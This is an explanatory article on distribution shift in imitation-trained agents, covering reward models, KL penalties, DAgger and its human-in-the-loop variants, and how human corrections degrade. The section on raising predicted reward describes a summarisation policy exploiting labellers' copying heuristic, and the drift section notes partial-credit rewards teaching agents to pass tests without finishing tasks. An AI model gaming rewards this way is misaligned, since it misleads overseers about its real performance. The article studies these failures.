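# Distribution shift in imitation-trained agents when human feedback cannot keep pace

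## Imitation, human feedback and reward models

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. A change in the world often causes it. An agent, meaning a program that takes actions, also causes it, because its actions determine which situations come next, and further training changes those actions. An agent first trained to copy people can end up in situations that nobody demonstrated, doing things that nobody has judged.

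People can correct an imitation-trained agent during training. Because people give corrections slowly, developers usually train a reward model on them and use its scores to guide the agent's training between corrections. This works only while the corrections and scores apply to the agent's current behaviour. One proposal is to limit how fast the agent changes so that the reward model can keep up. It is an open question whether this would keep the agent's behaviour in line with what people want over many rounds of training. Language models and robots provide the most evidence on this question.

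### Policies and demonstrations

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. It can be as simple as a thermostat's rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a language model, the policy is a large neural network that takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In a robot, the network takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, π0.6 from the company Physical Intelligence, which uses up to four camera images and issues fifty commands at a time, enough for one second of movement.

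Each policy has a behaviour distribution, which describes how often it reaches each situation and how often it takes each action there. Two policies that differ a little at every step can have very different behaviour distributions a hundred steps later.

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as people did in recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The training program shows the network a recorded situation and adjusts the network to make the action the person took more probable. *RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, gives the objective as maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions, which does not measure whether those actions were good.

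For robots, a demonstration is typically a recording of an operator steering the arms by remote control, and the large training sets contain tens of thousands of hours of these recordings. For language models, it is a prompt with a written answer. A network that has only learned to continue web text may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. After behavioural cloning on question-and-answer pairs, it replies that the capital is Paris. According to Lambert, early recipes used about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, a later, openly documented recipe, used about a million, most of which came from other models, so "acting as people did" now describes language models only loosely.

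Developers rarely train agents by imitation alone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, explain that a robot's small errors compound as it strays from what it was shown, and that a cloned policy can at best match its demonstrations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine, and that judging an attempt is much easier than performing the task well.

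Xu and colleagues trained a robot to push an Ethernet plug into a recessed port. The cloned policy would approach, back off, readjust and try again. After further training on human judgements of success or failure, half of the robot's insertions were faster than the fastest human demonstration. When a first push failed, the robot kept up the pressure and wiggled the plug, which no operator had shown it. This improvement was harmless, but it was also a case of distribution shift, because the demonstrations contain no information on whether wiggling is acceptable and only a person watching the new behaviour could judge that.

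### Four ways to correct an agent

Corrective feedback is a person's response to what the agent did. It comes in several forms, which require different amounts of effort from the person.

The most explicit feedback is a relabelled action. A reviewer looks at a situation the agent reached and records what it should have done, for instance by rewriting a bad sentence in a model's answer. In a takeover, the person acts during the task. Xu and colleagues let an operator take the controls; the operator's commands replace the policy's until the takeover ends, and are kept in the training data as movements the policy should stay close to.

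A good/bad mark takes less effort to give. At the end of each attempt at the Ethernet task, the operator recorded one bit, success or failure. To give a pairwise preference, a person chooses the better of two attempts. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe people picking the better of two chatbot conversations. Such comparisons became common partly because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that labellers could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, so they had labellers pick the best of four texts instead, which also spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers.

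Relabelled actions and takeovers give the agent actions to imitate, so they can be used directly for behavioural cloning. Marks and preferences indicate how well the agent did but not what it should have done, so another mechanism is needed to turn them into better behaviour.

### The reward model and its loss

A reward model is a network trained to predict human judgements. For language models, developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that puts out one number, the score R, for a prompt and an answer together. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

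P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is one half. If the first scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between scores. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers.

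To fit the model, the training program goes through the recorded choices and computes for each one

loss = −log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

If the reward model scores both answers the same, it gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the chosen one, and the loss is −log(0.5) = ln 2, about 0.693. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer higher by 2, but rises to 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer higher by 2, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The reward model loss is the average over a set of comparisons, so it depends on both the model and the set. The same model can have a low loss on comparisons between last month's answers and a loss near 0.693 on this month's.

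A loss of zero isn't a realistic target either, because people disagree. If three people in four prefer a to b, the best possible prediction is a 0.75 probability that a is preferred, which gives an average loss of 0.56. Disagreement on this scale is common. When Ziegler and colleagues judged texts themselves, they agreed with one another on the best of four about 60% of the time, where random picking would give 25%. A loss of 0.6 may therefore be close to the best possible on one set of comparisons and poor on another, depending on how much people disagree.

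The same log loss works for good/bad marks. The model then predicts the probability of "good" for a single attempt, and a constant guess of one half again gives a loss of ln 2. Robot systems often use a value function, a network closely related to a reward model. Amin and colleagues train one to estimate from camera images how many steps remain until the task succeeds, using the operators' success and failure labels as ground truth. This estimate rises when the robot fumbles. Xu and colleagues use the human verdict directly as the reward and train a similar network, a critic, to predict it, though they suggest that a reward model could one day give the verdict instead of the operator.

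### Raising the predicted reward

Once a reward model has been trained, reinforcement learning can run without people rating each answer. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the policy to make answers that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. The cycle repeats with the updated policy. Casper and colleagues describe the whole method as three repeated steps: collect feedback on samples from the policy, fit the reward model, and optimise the policy against it. One pass through all three steps is a feedback round.

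The method can produce outputs that labellers strongly prefer. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of an imitation-trained model in 97% of cases, and to the human-written reference summaries in 96%. These figures overstate the policy's quality, because it had learned to copy whole sentences from the posts, and the researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. The reward model had captured the labellers' preferences, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted.

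Describing how far a policy has moved requires a fixed point to measure from. This is the reference policy, often the imitation-trained one from which reinforcement learning started. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For each possible answer, take the probability under the new policy and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability; then add up the results:

KL(new, old) = Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / old(y) ).

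If a policy used to choose between two answers at 50/50 and now chooses them at 90/10, its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. The divergence depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them in the formula gives 0.51 nats.

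The expected KL divergences of successive tokens add up over a longer text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories cheerfully, they steered it to a total divergence of 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens. That is about 0.42 nats per token, slightly more than the divergence from shifting a 50/50 choice to 90/10 at every token. Many systems keep the policy near its reference by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, so a policy 10 nats from its reference may behave better or worse than the reference.

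### Training runs faster than people can judge

Policies can be updated faster than people can judge their outputs. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs, the policy wrote 2 million summaries in batches of 512, with four updates on each batch, for about 15,600 updates in all. Labellers supplied at most 60,000 choices over the same period, roughly one for every 33 summaries. The researchers fitted the reward model twenty times, so the policy averaged about 780 updates between fittings. They designed training to pause when labels fell behind schedule and resume once labellers caught up.

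Most systems do not make the agent wait for human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this part of what makes the method practical, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) says that having people judge every response is usually infeasible because of the cost. Developers instead collect judgements in batches. For the chat models of 2022 and 2023, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes weekly collection, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model, reports more than a million comparisons in fourteen weekly batches.

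The reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took about 80 hours, roughly half of a week-long labelling cycle. Training could run that fast because much of the reward came from automatic checks of answers to reasoning problems. When the reward has to come from human judgement, people cannot supply it as fast as the hardware can use it.

With robots, the human verdict arrives promptly at the end of each attempt but contains little information. Xu and colleagues' experiments ran for 400 to 1,000 attempts, with one success-or-failure mark for each and an occasional takeover. Their training procedure updated the critic at least five times for every fifth of a second of movement. A minute of robot data was therefore used for at least 1,500 updates to the critic and half as many to the policy, all based on a few bits of human judgement.

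Some developers have closed much of the gap by collecting feedback from ordinary use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns its users' reactions to a coding model into rewards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can ship a newly trained version as often as every five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training. Cursor reports a turnaround of 1.5 to 2 hours for its code-completion model. This speed depends on tasks being short. Users of the coding model now typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and seek human input only every few hours or less often. More capable agents would then get corrections later, however fast the training software is.

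Until new human feedback arrives, the policy trains on a reward model fitted to judgements of its earlier behaviour. A few hundred updates may do no harm, but with enough of them the policy can produce answers unlike any that people compared. At that point, a higher score no longer necessarily means better behaviour. Researchers call training past this point overoptimisation.

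## How an imitation-trained agent drifts away from its demonstrations

An imitation-trained agent drifts away from its demonstrations through its own errors and through further training. Errors cause drift even if nobody changes the network, and this drift starts over with each new task. The changes from further training persist across tasks and build up over many updates.

While the agent is still supposed to copy the demonstrator, an expert can correct an error by giving the right action. Once reinforcement learning has begun, a departure from the demonstrations may be an improvement, so comparing the agent with the demonstrator is no longer enough to judge whether the agent acted well.

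### How small errors add up

An agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next, which can make further mistakes more likely, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from an agent's errors can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

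Suppose a task takes T steps, and in situations from the demonstrations the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability e. Each step off course costs 1. Until its first mistake the agent is in situations the demonstrator could have reached, so its error rate is e. After the first mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, where e gives no information about its behaviour, and in the worst case it is wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1. Multiplying each of these costs by e and adding them up gives

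e · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e · T(T + 1)/2,

or roughly half of T²e. If the errors are concentrated at the start of the task, the total can be twice as large, so the general bound is T²e.

In a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.01, an agent that never recovers is on course at step t only if it made no mistake in the first t steps, which has probability 0.99^t. On average it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course, while an agent that recovers at once spends about 1. The bound is 100 here, which is uninformative because the task has only 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see with rarer errors. At an error rate of 0.001, the agent that never recovers is off course for about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many.

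Occasional lucky recoveries do not help much. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction depends on the one before, so a mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With a training error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 29 wrong outputs in 100.

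### DAgger: labels for the agent's own situations

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and the training program fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
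4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

With these labels, the developer can measure the error rate e in the agent's own situations and recalculate how much its errors can add to the total cost. If the agent controls the first t steps of a task and the expert controls the rest, letting the agent keep control for one more step changes the outcome only if it picks a wrong action at that step, which happens with probability e. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each extra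 step under the agent's control then adds at most ue, so T steps add at most uTe.

If the expert can undo any mistake within about three steps, u is about 3, and an agent with an error rate of 0.01 loses at most about 3 steps in 100. But if a robot drops and breaks a glass, the expert has no recovery to demonstrate, so DAgger cannot teach one. In such tasks u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²e.

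Retraining changes the policy, so the new policy reaches situations that nobody has labelled yet. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error rate in its own situations within about 1/T of what the best single policy could achieve on the data from all rounds. If no available policy can imitate the expert across all those situations, more rounds will not fix that. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which is roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The simple linear models in the paper's experiments had such a loss, but large neural networks do not, so the guarantee is only a guide for them.

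In the experiments with the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program acted as the expert, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one. DAgger's later rounds included that situation, and Mario learned to get free.

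DAgger requires much more of the expert than giving demonstrations does. The expert has to label situations that they did not reach themselves and might never have reached, and people do not always do this well.

### When cloning works without corrections

The T²e bound describes the worst case, and cloning often does far better. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains this by sorting imitation problems into three regimes.

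In the "easy" regime, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, so enough data can bring the error rate close to zero, leaving few errors to compound. The researchers tried plain cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. On one simulated running task, the cloned policy averaged 4,605 points, against 4,487 for the demonstrator. On a task with a four-legged body, it averaged 3,353 against the demonstrator's 4,186, though scores varied widely. They concluded that these popular benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that developers run into with real robots and cars.

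In the "Goldilocks" regime, the network cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every situation that the agent will reach. If the agent reaches no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, cloning loses at most TCue. For a 100-step task with e = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, this bound is half a step, compared with 10 steps under the T²e bound. A simulator can show where the agent tends to go, so that training can give more weight to demonstrations from those situations. If the weights are accurate, this removes C from the bound without any new labels.

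In the "hard" regime, the network cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, and the agent reaches situations the demonstrator never visits. Only asking the demonstrator further questions can then reduce the cost to order Te.

An imitation-trained agent can end up in situations that its demonstrations do not cover. For example, a self-driving car's network may receive the previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking are usually still braking a moment later, so the network can predict the demonstrations well by repeating the previous action. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input that predicts more braking, and the car keeps braking. Tests on held-out demonstrations do not reveal the problem, because in them the previous action was always the human driver's.

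The T²e bound also assumes that the error rate stays fixed as the task gets longer, which may be too pessimistic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra on cloning with log loss, the usual loss for language models. Added up over a demonstration, log loss measures how probable the policy makes the whole sequence of actions, so keeping it low limits the chance that the agent ever leaves the demonstrator's path. If one network handles every step, a longer demonstration brings more chances to make a mistake but also more training examples, and the two effects can cancel out. The extra cost, as a share of a run's maximum possible cost, then need not grow with T. This result requires a network that can represent the demonstrator's policy.

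Both results also depend on the agent being able to match the demonstrator's action exactly. A language model can do this because it chooses from a finite list of tokens. A robot that sets a joint angle will almost never match the demonstrator's command exactly, even if it comes very close. Its exact-match error rate is therefore 1 however good it is, which makes any bound that multiplies this rate by T useless.

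Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small differences of this kind can grow exponentially. In some problems, the agent's error when it runs for T steps is at least on the order of 1.05^T times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 after 50 steps and about 130 after 100. The result holds even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves, and even if the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably.

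The proof uses two physical systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has an expert policy that keeps it stable but makes the other unstable. An agent that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert. Because the demonstrations don't show which system the agent is in, an agent that imitates well on them will make small errors that grow in one of the two. In a simulation of a similar problem, random commands caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than all the learned policies.

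The theorem covers only "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and add at most a fixed amount of random noise. Many robot policies are not simple in this sense. Some output a chunk of actions at once, as π0.6 does with its fifty commands, and others use diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. Both approaches reduced the errors in the simulation. Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent the exponential growth in errors even for simple policies. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth.

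The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, worst case (Ross and Bagnell) | Error rate e in the demonstrator's situations; no recovery | Up to T²e |
| DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | Error rate e in the agent's own situations; one mistake costs at most u | Up to uTe |
| Cloning with good coverage (Spencer and colleagues) | The agent reaches no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator | Up to TCue |
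| Cloning with log loss (Foster, Block and Misra) | The network can represent the demonstrator; exact matches are possible | Need not grow with T, as a share of the maximum |
| Continuous actions (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Simple policies; narrow demonstrations; unknown physics | In some problems, at least order 1.05^T times the training error, up to a ceiling |

### Expert corrections for language agents

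Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so they should be among this theory's favourable cases. But as agents they work through long tasks, and everything they have written so far becomes part of their next input. A wrong guess about where a software bug is stays in that input for the rest of the task, much like the car's record of its own braking.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. They converted the work of a smaller "student" model and a stronger "expert" model into numerical representations and found that the gap between the two grew as the task went on.

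To reduce the gap, the researchers let the student begin each task and switched to the expert at a random turn within the first 30. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. They trained the student only on the expert's turns, and only on attempts whose final code passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the success rate was 14% higher in relative terms than with ordinary cloning for a student with 7 billion parameters, and 13% higher for one with 32 billion.

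This method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because once the expert takes over, the situations are no longer ones the student would have reached. But each attempt runs to the end, so the tests can filter out failures. That filter was not enough by itself, because some successful attempts contained long loops in which the student read one piece of a file after another, and training on them made the student much worse. The researchers also removed attempts with three identical actions or twenty file-reading commands in a row.

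*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher model, chosen at random, acted, and the student acted more often as training went on. The teacher also recorded what it would have done at every turn, and the student trained on those labels. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 27.3% and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best alternative, in which the student acted alone and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. A variant in which the teacher took over once and finished the task, much as in Lauffer's method, beat cloning but only roughly matched that alternative.

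*LLM4Cov* (2026) also uses this idea. It trains a model in stages to write test programs, collecting new examples at each stage as the model's behaviour changes.

These gains suggest that labeling the situations an agent itself reaches still helps modern language models. In both software experiments, though, the expert was another model. Fatigue does not limit a model's ability to label every turn of a long task, so the experiments do not show that people could do the same.

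### Drift caused by further training

Reinforcement learning changes a policy whether or not the policy makes mistakes. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language agents that learn long tasks. It defines policy drift as the tendency of an agent's actual behaviour to move away from the behaviour the training update assumes. This is narrower than drift away from demonstrations, but the two are connected because an update based on outdated behaviour can push the policy towards behaviour nobody intended.

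Their main experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing and running code. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks for 90 steps, with 32 attempts at every task in each step. The reward was 1 if the final result passed all of the task's automatic tests and 0 otherwise, so it involved no human judgement. The success rate on new tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5% under the same limits on turns and text. Most of the change was therefore useful, at least by the measure of these tests.

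The researchers identified four causes of harmful drift. To measure each one, they retrained the model with a single safeguard removed.

The largest effect came from reusing old attempts. To save computing time, developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their summaries. By the second update, the policy has changed from the one that produced the batch. Splitting each batch across two updates lowered the success rate by 17.4 points. That variant also made twice as many updates, so outdated data may not explain the whole drop.

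Narrowing had the next largest effect. Repeated training on the same tasks makes successful patterns more and more probable until the agent hardly tries anything else. A small KL penalty counteracted this, and removing it lowered performance by 7.0 points. The versions with and without the penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about step 70, the version without it plateaued at 81.6% on a separate set of development tasks, while the other reached 87.3%.

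By then the entropy of the unpenalised policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen to 0.038 nats, compared with 0.217 for the penalised policy. When choosing between two options, a policy with an entropy of 0.217 nats picks the less likely one about once in 18 times, while a policy with an entropy of 0.038 nats picks it about once in 160.

A third cause was the way the training program averaged the loss. If every attempt counts equally whatever its length, each action in a long attempt counts for less. Long attempts are often the ones in which the agent makes a mistake and recovers, so this averaging steers it towards short attempts and away from the recoveries it most needs to learn. The resulting drop was 5.4 points. The last cause was partial credit. Rewarding the agent for passing some of the tests can teach it to pass those tests without completing the task, but here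 the drop was only 1.8 points.

These figures come from one training run per variant, so the small differences are uncertain. Pu and colleagues also applied their method to software repair, where it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 31.3% to 47.9%, but the breakdown by cause comes only from AppWorld. The problem was also easier to manage than it would be with human feedback, because automatic tests apply the same standard to the agent's thousandth attempt as to its first, however much its behaviour has changed.

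## What drift does to the quality of human corrections

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert can correctly label any situation the agent reaches. Planning programs and strong language models come close to this, but people do not. A person's correction depends on whether they are in control, how fast they react, what they have seen the agent do before, and how convincing its output looks. Drift worsens some of these problems by taking the agent into situations people know less well and changing the behaviour they judge it against.

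### Labelling without control

People steer partly by watching how a vehicle or robot responds to each command. In the basic form of DAgger, they lose this feedback because they only watch the agent and record what it should have done. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how well people can give corrections this way.

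Ten Berkeley students familiar with robotics taught a robot arm to push one object in a cluster of four at least 10 cm away from the others. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller and then trained the robot further in two separate ways. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and used a mouse to mark the movement it should have made at each moment. The researchers retrained the robot after the first 20 of these attempts, as DAgger requires.

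Robots that learned only from demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of test attempts. Robots that learned from labels people entered with a mouse succeeded in about 40%, even though those labels covered situations the robots had reached themselves.

Part of the reason may be that the robot's early attempts left it in awkward positions, where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which gave the network more complicated behaviour to learn. But the labels were also poor. Five of the students gave five more demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, so for the arm movement the labels account for about 5% of the variation in the original commands. The students had steered into these situations themselves, so their labels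 for the robot's stranger positions may have been worse. With only ten participants, the study can't show how much each cause contributed.

Laskey and colleagues also proved that even perfect labels can fail to help. In their example, an agent makes three turns and can only learn "always left" or "always right". Always left is better, but a few unlucky demonstrations can lead the agent to start with "always right". The expert then labels its first turn "left". Because the agent turned right, it is now on a route where the correct label for the next two turns is "right". Each round adds two "right" labels for every "left" label, so more rounds do not change the result. A large network could learn a different direction for each turn, which makes this failure less likely in practice.

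### Taking over the controls

Another option is to let the expert decide when to step in. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced a "human-gated" version of DAgger in which the agent acts until the expert thinks it has become unsafe. The expert then takes over, brings the agent back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during the takeover go into the training data, so every label comes from someone who could see its effect.

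The researchers compared this with a version of DAgger that randomly carries out either the expert's action or the agent's at each time step. The expert's share of control started at 85% and fell to about 44% by the fifth round. Sharing control this way can make the steering feel delayed to a driver, and people are sensitive to such delays.

The task was to steer around stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart on a simulated two-lane road. All methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and collected about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger's driving became unstable in the later rounds, when the expert had the least control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay made the driver's labels worse, but they did not measure label quality.

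The researchers also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers acknowledge that this was too little driving for firm conclusions.

A human takeover always comes after the agent's mistake. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback on it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In that time, a car moving at 5 metres per second travels 1 to 4 metres, and a robot running at fifty commands a second carries out 10 to 40. Taking the controls probably takes longer than scoring the agent's behaviour.

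Because of this delay, HG-DAgger's recordings, which start once the expert has control, show how to get out of a bad situation but not what the agent should have done just before it. A training program could also treat the moments before a takeover as bad behaviour, but it would have to estimate how far back the mistake began. MacGlashan and colleagues faced the same problem with marks, and their program assigns each mark to the agent's action a fixed number of steps earlier.

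HG-DAgger also requires someone to watch the agent constantly. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for tasks in which people cannot recognise danger and react quickly. Faster agents are therefore harder to correct this way, even if they make no more mistakes than slower ones.

### Letting the agent ask for help

If the agent asks for help when it is unsure, the supervisor can do other work in between. But every request interrupts that work, and the supervisor has to understand the situation before they can help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, express the total cost as

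burden = L · C + D,

where C is the number of times control changes hands, D is the number of actions the person performs, and L is the time one change of control takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 changes of control and cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If changing control takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the person performs 20 actions either way.

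An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict when the agent's action would differ too much from the expert's. It uses this prediction both to start and to end expert takeovers, so control can switch back and forth rapidly. LazyDAgger ends a takeover only when the agent's proposed action is close to the expert's actual action. It also requires a closer match to end a takeover than to avoid starting one.

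Hoque and colleagues tested both rules on a robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. Without help, the cloned policy failed all ten attempts. With SafeDAgger's rule it succeeded twice, with 53 changes of control and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger's rule raised that to eight successes and interrupted the person far less, with 21 changes of control, though it required somewhat more human actions (43).

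In this test, the help affected only the attempts in progress, because the researchers did not retrain the policy on it. They also did not measure fatigue or confusion. They cite earlier research suggesting that frequent switching can leave supervisors with too little understanding of the situation to help well, but their own results show only that longer takeovers worked better.

The agent can also show the supervisor what it plans to do. In *ASKDAGGER* (2025), by Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, a robot that is unsure presents its plan, such as where it will pick up an object and put it down. The supervisor can approve the plan, show a better one, or relabel a wrong plan as the right response to a different command. If the robot was told to pick up a mug but plans to pick up a bowl, the relabeled plan becomes a demonstration for "pick up the bowl".

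The developer chooses how cautious the robot should be, for example by requiring it to ask about 90% of the actions that would fail. The robot asks whenever its uncertainty is above a threshold, and it also asks at random, with a 20% chance in the simulated tabletop experiments. Without the random questions, the teacher would never find out about mistakes the robot makes confidently. If the robot's uncertainty is above the threshold for a share s of the failures, it asks about s + 0.2(1 − s) of them in total, so s has to be 87.5% to reach the 90% target. The program keeps adjusting the threshold because training changes how uncertain the robot is.

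Across these tasks, robots trained this way did as well as or better than robots that could only ask for demonstrations, and they needed fewer demonstrations from the teacher. They also did better with objects outside the assigned training commands, partly because relabelled mistakes had provided examples of those objects.

The method suits plans that a person can check at a glance, but nobody could approve fifty motor commands a second. Luijkx and colleagues also assume that the teacher gives high-quality answers. A teacher who approves a bad plan adds it to the training data as an example to copy, and this mistake may be easier to make when approval is quicker.

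### Generating more recoveries from each correction

When people take over from the agent, they tend to steer smoothly back to safety. The recording therefore covers only a narrow path, and the agent may later stray just outside it. Researchers can widen the path by adding random disturbances while the person is in control, but this makes the robot harder to steer.

Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, add the disturbances after recording. Their program compares the policy's actions with the expert's along each recorded takeover to estimate how far the policy is likely to stray. It then creates starting positions at about that distance from the recorded path and calculates a smooth movement from each back to the path. The policy trains on these artificial recoveries as well as the original recordings.

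In a simulation of a three-jointed arm reaching past obstacles, the cloned policy succeeded 68.0% of the time. HG-DAgger raised this to 79.9% after one round of takeovers and 87.3% after five. The artificial recoveries raised these figures to 82.0% and 89.3%. Their average gain across all five rounds was 2.8 percentage points.

The gain was larger in a more realistic simulation, where a robot arm had to reach a lever inside a cluttered engine. HG-DAgger barely changed the cloned policy's success rate of 58.0%, because most collisions happened within the first second and the takeovers covered few of those moments. With artificial recoveries, the rate was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, though both standard errors exceed 4 points.

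The most useful disturbances got smaller as the policy improved. In the simpler simulation, they were 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step in the first round and 2 to 4 times by the fourth. Recoveries that suit an early policy can therefore be a poor fit for a later one, so the program has to generate new ones as the agent changes.

In both simulations, the expert was a planning program whose takeovers were reliable, so the results show how to learn more from good corrections. If a person had steered badly during a takeover, the same method would produce many examples of returning to a bad path.

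### Marks that depend on earlier behaviour

When people rate an agent's actions, they often compare them with what it did before. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain green squares. The workers rated every step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two runs, a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour, so all the workers saw the same first step.

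Workers' marks for this step depended on whether it improved on the behavior they had already seen. Those who had seen the bad dog praised it on average, with a mean mark of 9.8 and a median of 24. Those who had seen the alright dog or the good dog punished it on average, with mean marks of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such marks with the advantage function,

A(a) = Q(a) − V,

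where Q(a) is the value of taking action a and V is the average value of what the agent currently does. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. The detour then earns a mark of 5 from someone training the bad dog and −5 from someone training the good dog. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0, because it has neither improved nor got worse. In the experiment it was punished, so the formula captures the influence of earlier behaviour but not the exact marks.

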